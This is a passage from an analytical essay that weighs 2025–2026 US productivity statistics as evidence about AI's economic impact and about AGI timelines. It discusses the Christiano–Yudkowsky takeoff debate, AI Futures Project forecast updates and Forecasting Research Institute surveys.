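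| Bureau of Labor Statistics, revised | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Brynjolfsson, February 2026 (basis not stated) | about 2.7% | about 2.7% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives the first official figures, and Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reprints the release with the revised ones.

Part of the disagreement is about which periods to compare. In the Bureau's revised figures, productivity growth for the same year is 2.1% if you compare whole years and 2.5% if you compare final quarters.

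Brynjolfsson also relied on GDP growing at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. The official estimate, published on 20 February after his article, was 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. That difference would lower growth over the year to the fourth quarter by about 0.6 percentage points. So his estimate was reasonable given the numbers he used, but one of the most important turned out to be much too high.

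The jobs revision removed 403,000 jobs from a total of roughly 160 million, which raises output per worker by only about 0.25%. Even so, a routine correction like this can be as large as some estimates of AI's entire effect in a year.

Even if productivity sped up in 2025, AI may not be the reason. Tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. Suppose nine workers each produce $100,000 a year and a tenth produces $50,000. If the tenth leaves, average output rises from $95,000 to $100,000, even though none of the remaining workers produces more than before.

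Fortune reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation figures, or in the profit margins of large American companies outside the seven technology giants. Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, said in February that most studies of the whole economy had found limited evidence of a significant effect, according to CNA's *Fed must dig deep on AI impact to make right rate calls*.

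Imas disagrees. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he originally wrote that the gains in individual studies were not yet visible in national figures, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. The Bureau has since cut its estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 from 2.8% to 1.8%, which weakens his case but doesn't refute it.

Productivity growth beat expectations again in the third quarter of 2026, reaching an annual rate of 3.6% when economists had expected 2.8%, according to Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and the Bureau had just raised its second-quarter estimate from 1.4% to 2.1%.

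Productivity grew by 2.1% over the full year to that quarter, close to its average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019. Growth since 2019 has been faster than the 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, but the later period began three years before ChatGPT came out. Carollo and colleagues think most of the improvement began too early for generative AI to explain it. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, but the third-quarter figures give little reason to change that conclusion.

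When researchers at the San Francisco Fed tried to remove the effect of investment, they found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero, according to Mint. This is evidence against the idea that AI is already transforming ordinary work. The method may slightly understate AI's effect, because AI runs on chips and data centres, and removing the effect of investment in them can also remove some of the benefit of using them.

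### How large would the effect have to be?

A small effect of AI could be real and still be impossible to see in national statistics. A simple formula gives a rough idea of its size:

added productivity growth = rise in the share of working hours that use AI × share of time saved in those hours × share of the saved time that becomes output

The first term is the *rise* in use because growth depends on what changed during the year. If people used AI for the same share of hours as last year, and it was no more helpful, output would be higher than without AI but wouldn't grow any faster.

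Bick and colleagues found that the share of work hours spent using AI rose 1.6 percentage points, from 4.1% to 5.7%. If AI saves 15–30% of the time in those hours and people turn all the saved time into output, the increase adds 0.24–0.48 points to productivity growth. The Economist rounds this to 0.25–0.5 and calls it almost certainly too generous. Some workers will spend the saved time looking at their phones or correcting bad work that a colleague produced with AI.

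If only half of the saved time becomes output, the effect is 0.12–0.24 points. The estimates by Brynjolfsson and The Economist differ by 0.8 points, more than even the generous result. So the 2025 figures could neither confirm nor refute an effect of this size.

| Rise in share of hours using AI | Time saved in those hours | Saved time that becomes output | Added productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
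| 1.6 points (measured) | 15% | half | 0.12 points |
| 1.6 points (measured) | 30% | all | 0.48 points |
| 5.7 points (invented) | 30% | half | 0.86 points |
| 10 points (invented) | 80% | all | 8 points |

In the third row, the share of hours doubles from 5.7% to 11.4% in a single year. The effect would be about as large as the disagreement over 2025, so economists might begin to see it, especially if it lasted several years. In the last row, AI takes over most of the work in a tenth of all working hours within a year, which people would notice without subtle statistical methods.

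The measured rows have two weaknesses. They cover only late 2024 to mid-2025, and AI use may have grown much faster since then. The formula also relies on surveys of workers, so it misses work that AI agents do without a person involved, though national output should include the results of that work.

### What the data exclude

We can use national productivity to test the claim that AI is already replacing a large share of paid work. Suppose AI took over a tenth of paid work in the United States within two years. If the people it replaced found equally valuable work elsewhere, output per hour would rise by about 10%. If none of them found work, the country would produce the same output in 90% of the hours, and output per hour would rise by about 11%.

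At the rates recorded in 2025 and 2026, productivity grows only 4–5% in two years. For the claim to be true, everything else in the economy would have had to make workers about 5% less productive over the same period. No war on American soil or collapse in education occurred that could have done this.

There are two ways to rescue the claim, but I don't think either is remotely plausible. Firms might be paying people to sit at their desks while AI does their jobs, which would keep output per paid hour from rising. But the executives would have to be unaware of it, since nine in ten reported no effect. The J-curve could also hide some progress, but hiding this much would take an enormous surge in unrecorded investment.

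A smaller effect is much harder to rule out. If AI replaced 1% of paid work over two years, it would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which data revisions, immigration and investment in data centres could easily obscure.

### Strong AI that few people use, or weak AI that many people use

We also can't infer how capable AI is from the data, because a capable AI that people rarely use can save as much time as a weaker one they use more often. In one country, AI might save 70% of the time on any task, but people use it for only 2% of their working hours. In another, AI might save 10% of the time, and people use it for 14% of their hours. AI saves 1.4% of all working time in both countries, so their productivity figures could be identical even though the first country has far better AI.

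American workers used AI for 5.7% of their hours in mid-2025, and surveys up to early 2026 found that only about one in ten used it at work every day. So the United States doesn't look like a country where workers use AI heavily and get nothing from it. But the surveys don't show why use is low. AI might not be good enough, as Patel would say, or firms might not have worked out what to do with it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would say.

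The best way to find out is to look at firms and occupations that use AI heavily. If AI is very capable but most people haven't adopted it, heavy users should be producing much more than similar firms that don't use it, and the difference should appear in finished products and sales. If even heavy users gain little, slow adoption is a poor explanation for AI's limited economic impact. Studies should compare the same firms before and after they adopted AI, because Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use it in the first place.

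The most useful figures are also rather old. The one for working hours dates from mid-2025, and the executives had answered their questions by January 2026, when the best AI agents could complete far fewer of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index than they can now. A model released in September 2026 could be much better than its predecessors and still not have had time to affect any of these figures.

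## How far should weak productivity data move a forecast of AGI?

American productivity grew at close to its usual rate in 2025 and 2026. How much this should change a forecast of AGI depends on how much less likely such growth would be if AGI were close than if it were not. If such growth would be likely even with AGI close, it is only weak evidence that AGI is far off.

### An invented example

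Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will match people at most cognitive work by 2030. If it won't, she thinks there is a 95% chance that productivity will grow no faster than usual over the next two years. If it will, she still puts that chance at 80%, because firms may be slow to use the early versions.

In 1,000 hypothetical futures, AGI arrives by 2030 in 400. Productivity stays flat in 320 of those 400 and in 570 of the other 600. AGI therefore arrives in 320 of the 890 futures with flat productivity, or 36%. Two years of flat productivity should lower her forecast by only four percentage points, from 40% to 36%.

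She should react much more strongly if she had expected AI to transform ordinary work on the way to AGI.

| Chance of flat productivity if AGI is coming by 2030 | Her forecast after flat productivity | Her forecast after a surge |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36% | 73% |
| 30% | 17% | 90% |

In the first row, a surge would nearly double her forecast, while flat productivity would barely lower it. These responses are consistent because she gives flat productivity an 89% chance and a surge an 11% chance, so a likely small fall balances an unlikely large rise.

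She also shouldn't count the same evidence more than once. If she treated each of the eight quarters as a separate result, with the same 80% and 95%, her forecast would fall to 14%. But whatever keeps productivity flat in one quarter, such as slow adoption, will probably keep it flat in the next, so she learns much less from the later quarters than from the first.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the last years before takeoff

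In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Christiano calls this a "slow takeoff" because the economy would speed up in stages. He argues that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, and that companies will make each version as useful as they can.

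Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, rejected this in an online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He thought growth would most likely stay on trend until the world suddenly ended. His main reason was regulation. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add little to output. Similarly, he thought a company might be able to build a true self-driving car but not get approval to sell it before the world ended.

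Yudkowsky also denied that a slightly worse technology usually has a slightly smaller effect. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of the machinery of the human brain but don't get a tenth of the way to the moon. Christiano answered that evolution never tried to make chimpanzees useful, whereas AI companies are trying to sell something. He also thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build the new factories, robots and solar panels.

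Flat growth counts against Christiano's prediction only if takeoff is expected soon. Suppose someone expects world output to double during 2031. On Christiano's view, a four-year doubling has to finish before then, so it must begin by the start of 2027. If output grows by only 3% in 2027, it has to grow by 25% a year for the next three years to double by the end of 2030. If it also grows by only 3% in 2028, it has to grow by 37% a year for the remaining two. Each year of ordinary growth makes the combination of a slow takeoff and an early date harder to believe.

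Growth that steep at the end is less absurd than it sounds. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that it is hard to draw a plausible picture in which AI shows up in GDP well before it becomes superintelligent. A reply published with it imagines that AI can replace people perfectly and that its output triples every year. If people's output stays at 100, AI adds this much growth:

| Year | AI output at the start | AI output at the end | Growth in total output |
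|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 7% |
| 4 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 33.3 | 100 | 50% |
| 6 | 100 | 300 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles from year 2 to year 5, and a little ordinary growth would complete the doubling, so this scenario meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. Yet in year 1, only five years before the economy doubles in a single year, AI adds just 0.8 percentage points to growth. Economists disagree by about that much over American productivity in 2025. Weak links would slow growth at every stage.

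Yudkowsky expected flat growth, so the figures for 2025 and 2026 don't count against him. They don't support him much either, because people who think AGI is decades away expected the same thing.

### Giving up the date or giving up the boom

Someone who believed that AGI was near and that an economic boom would come first can respond to flat growth either by expecting AGI later or by no longer expecting the boom to come first.

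The invented forecaster's 40% covers two equally likely cases. The chance of seeing flat productivity now is only 30% if a boom comes before AGI, and 93% if it doesn't. After two flat years, her forecast of AGI by 2030 falls from 40% to 30%. But if AGI does arrive by then, she now thinks there is a 76% chance that it will come without a boom, up from 50%. The flat data changed her forecast of AGI less than her view of what the last years before it would look like.

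People with short timelines have a reason not to expect an economic boom before AGI. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP if firms used it wherever it was profitable. Davidson's median estimate for the gap was three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. The gap should be shorter if AGI is easy to build, so the people who expect AGI soonest should also expect the least economic warning.

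AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, describes an AI company that automates its own research before most of the wider economy changes. Under this scenario, one would expect roughly ordinary national productivity in 2026, so such data is only slight evidence against it.

In 2020, Kokotajlo objected to the popular inference that anyone who saw a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 must also see nearly a 50% chance of 8% world growth by 2025. World growth is still about 3%, so people who accept that inference should now think transformative AI by 2032 is very unlikely. Kokotajlo rejected it because he thought technology might spread slowly or stay in a few hands, so he can consistently change his forecast much less than they should.

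### Can anything refute a forecast with no economic warning?

If flat productivity hardly counts against short timelines, they look suspiciously hard to disprove. Perhaps nothing would count against them until the date has passed. Christiano made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's view, which seemed to him to predict "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand". He suggested a bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in one year before AI destroyed the world. Yudkowsky said that such growth, unless it was a rebound from a pandemic, would look much more like Christiano's picture, but that his own model didn't rule it out. The bet was also flawed because Yudkowsky could win it only after everyone was dead.

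Christiano was right that GDP couldn't test Yudkowsky's view in time. But forecasters can commit to other signs, and the two men eventually found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a 2022 post, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, while Yudkowsky's figure was above 16%. A gold medal was therefore at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, so it should have moved someone who had trusted them equally to at least two to one in his favour.

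Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

In July 2025, Google's Gemini reached a gold-medal score at the IMO within the time limit, as Willison describes. A reader's comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* judged that such results came close to a win for Yudkowsky but didn't yet meet the exact terms of the bet. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that earlier systems were already at about that level. People who had followed those systems therefore knew most of the news before the contest. A mathematics medal also bears on only a small part of Yudkowsky's view, most of which concerns what happens after AI becomes far more capable than it was in 2025.

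The AI Futures Project has tied its forecasts to more indicators than Yudkowsky did. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can finish at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Another is how much AI speeds up programming. If time horizons stopped growing for a year, or if AI sped up programming no more in 2028 than it does now, Kokotajlo and his colleagues would have to expect AGI later or admit that their method had failed.

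These signs test only part of the forecast. Time horizons could keep growing on schedule without leading to AGI, and the AI Futures Project concedes that perhaps no finite time horizon would be enough to automate programming. Its forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible. If AGI came late, the forecasters could blame a new law or a cautious company, unless they had said beforehand what would count as a slowdown.

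### Waiting for GDP can be just as safe

People who dismiss every new AI ability until GDP moves have the same problem, because GDP takes years to respond and so they can't be proved wrong in time to be useful. When AI passes a professional exam, a sceptic might say that exams aren't work. When it completes freelance projects, he says that projects aren't jobs, and when it does whole jobs at one company, he points out that GDP hasn't changed. Each objection could be correct, and earlier AI did pass exams while failing at ordinary work, but if he always has another objection, no ability could change his mind.

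He could avoid this by naming a sign that should appear sooner than GDP growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* asks which measures would have shown computers replacing typists, since GDP did not. The number of typists would have been a good start. For insurers today, a similar measure might be the number of staff needed to settle 1,000 claims. A sceptic could say he doesn't expect this number to halve at any large insurer by 2029, and that he would take AGI by 2035 much more seriously if it did.

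Patel's view is easier to check than those of most people who judge AI progress by economic results. He has said which ability he thinks is missing, learning on the job, and how much revenue he expects by 2030.

### What forecasters updated on in 2026

In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 2 April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for an "Automated Coder" earlier because AI had become better at programming. The project defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a much narrower milestone than AGI. Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

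Kokotajlo and Lifland had both decided that time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. They had estimated a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo now cut to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change is more open to dispute because it made the target easier to reach.

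When readers asked in the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) what else might change the forecasters' minds, the reply mentioned studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI coding revenue if it looked likely to overtake the combined income of all software engineers. The next update, on 16 August, added coding speed and the revenue of the leading AI developer as separate ways to forecast the Automated Coder.

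The coding method extrapolates how much faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. Kokotajlo estimated that AI makes them twice as fast, that the gain (the speed multiple minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make the work 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

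The date depends heavily on these estimates:

- If programmers now work only 1.2 times as fast, the upper end of what METR's trial suggested, the date moves to about May 2029.
- If they do work twice as fast but the gain takes ten months to double, it moves to early 2030.

Part of the evidence for rapid doubling comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported working 1.25 times as fast with AI in one survey and 4 times as fast seven months later. The first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a different kind of average, so they are only loosely comparable. Programmers have also badly misjudged how much AI helps them in the past. The AI Futures Project correctly answers that a constant bias would still leave a steep rise, but enthusiasm for AI may have grown, and the bias with it.

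Revenue provides an economic test of the forecast. The leading developer's revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue would grow 4.7-fold in a year. That is slightly below the expected range, which is mild evidence for a later AGI date, though one quarter shouldn't change the forecast much.

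All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the numbers that went into each method, and they admit they may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing. Their co-author Brendan Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident, so he lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had changed the forecast. It hadn't, because the forecasters already expected a more powerful model every few months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* treats surprises similarly. Two new coding models were much better than its author had expected, but he thought this alone justified only a small change, since some models are bound to be large improvements. The next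 models also beat expectations, which was harder to attribute to chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, uses a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as a person, and outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Unlike DeepMind's levels of AGI, this definition limits the price, but a system could still meet it before any firm had bought it.

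Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying by 80% to remove that assumption gives very roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The successful forecasters' median date was 2047. Strictly, these are predictions about what a panel will say. The institute had to correct an earlier report, discussed under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, because of how it presented a question of this type.

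The change measured in the panel's forecasts since 2025 is about AI's effect on society by 2040, not the date of AGI. On a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the successful forecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Both changes are small, and about three quarters of the participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

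Some of the experts' shorter-term forecasts may have been too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours with 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### What a fair economic test needs

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 successful forecasters what would follow if AI achieved certain results in tests of its ability to do AI research. The aim, according to METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), was to learn how to interpret such results and where experts disagreed. Asking beforehand also makes it harder for people to interpret a result afterwards to fit what they already believed.

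A fair economic test of AGI should work the same way. Before anyone sees the data, the people proposing the test should agree on a definition of AGI, the date by which it is supposed to exist, the size of the economic effect they expect, and how long that effect should take to appear.

Suppose a company says in January 2030 that it has met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. The company and its critics agree to test the claim by measuring output per hour in American insurance, accounting and software. They allow two years for firms to adopt the system, so the test is whether output per hour grows by at least 6% a year, on average, from 2032 to 2034. They also agree to cancel the test if the government bans the product or there is a major war.

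Both sides then have to state probabilities. They might give growth that fast a 70% chance if the company is right about its system and a 5% chance if it is wrong. An observer who thought the claim was 50% likely to be true should raise that to 93% if productivity grows that fast and lower it to 24% if it doesn't.

The company might say after a failure that firms needed ten years. That could be true, but it would mean the chance of passing by 2034 was never 70%. If the chance was 10%, a failure should only have moved the observer from 50% to 49%, and a pass should have moved her to 67%, not 93%. The company has to choose between the strong test and the weak one before the results come in.

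Moll's bet against explosive growth sets a growth threshold and a date, which makes it easy to settle. But it doesn't define AGI or specify how soon after AGI's arrival the growth should appear, so people could still disagree about whether AGI exists, whoever wins.
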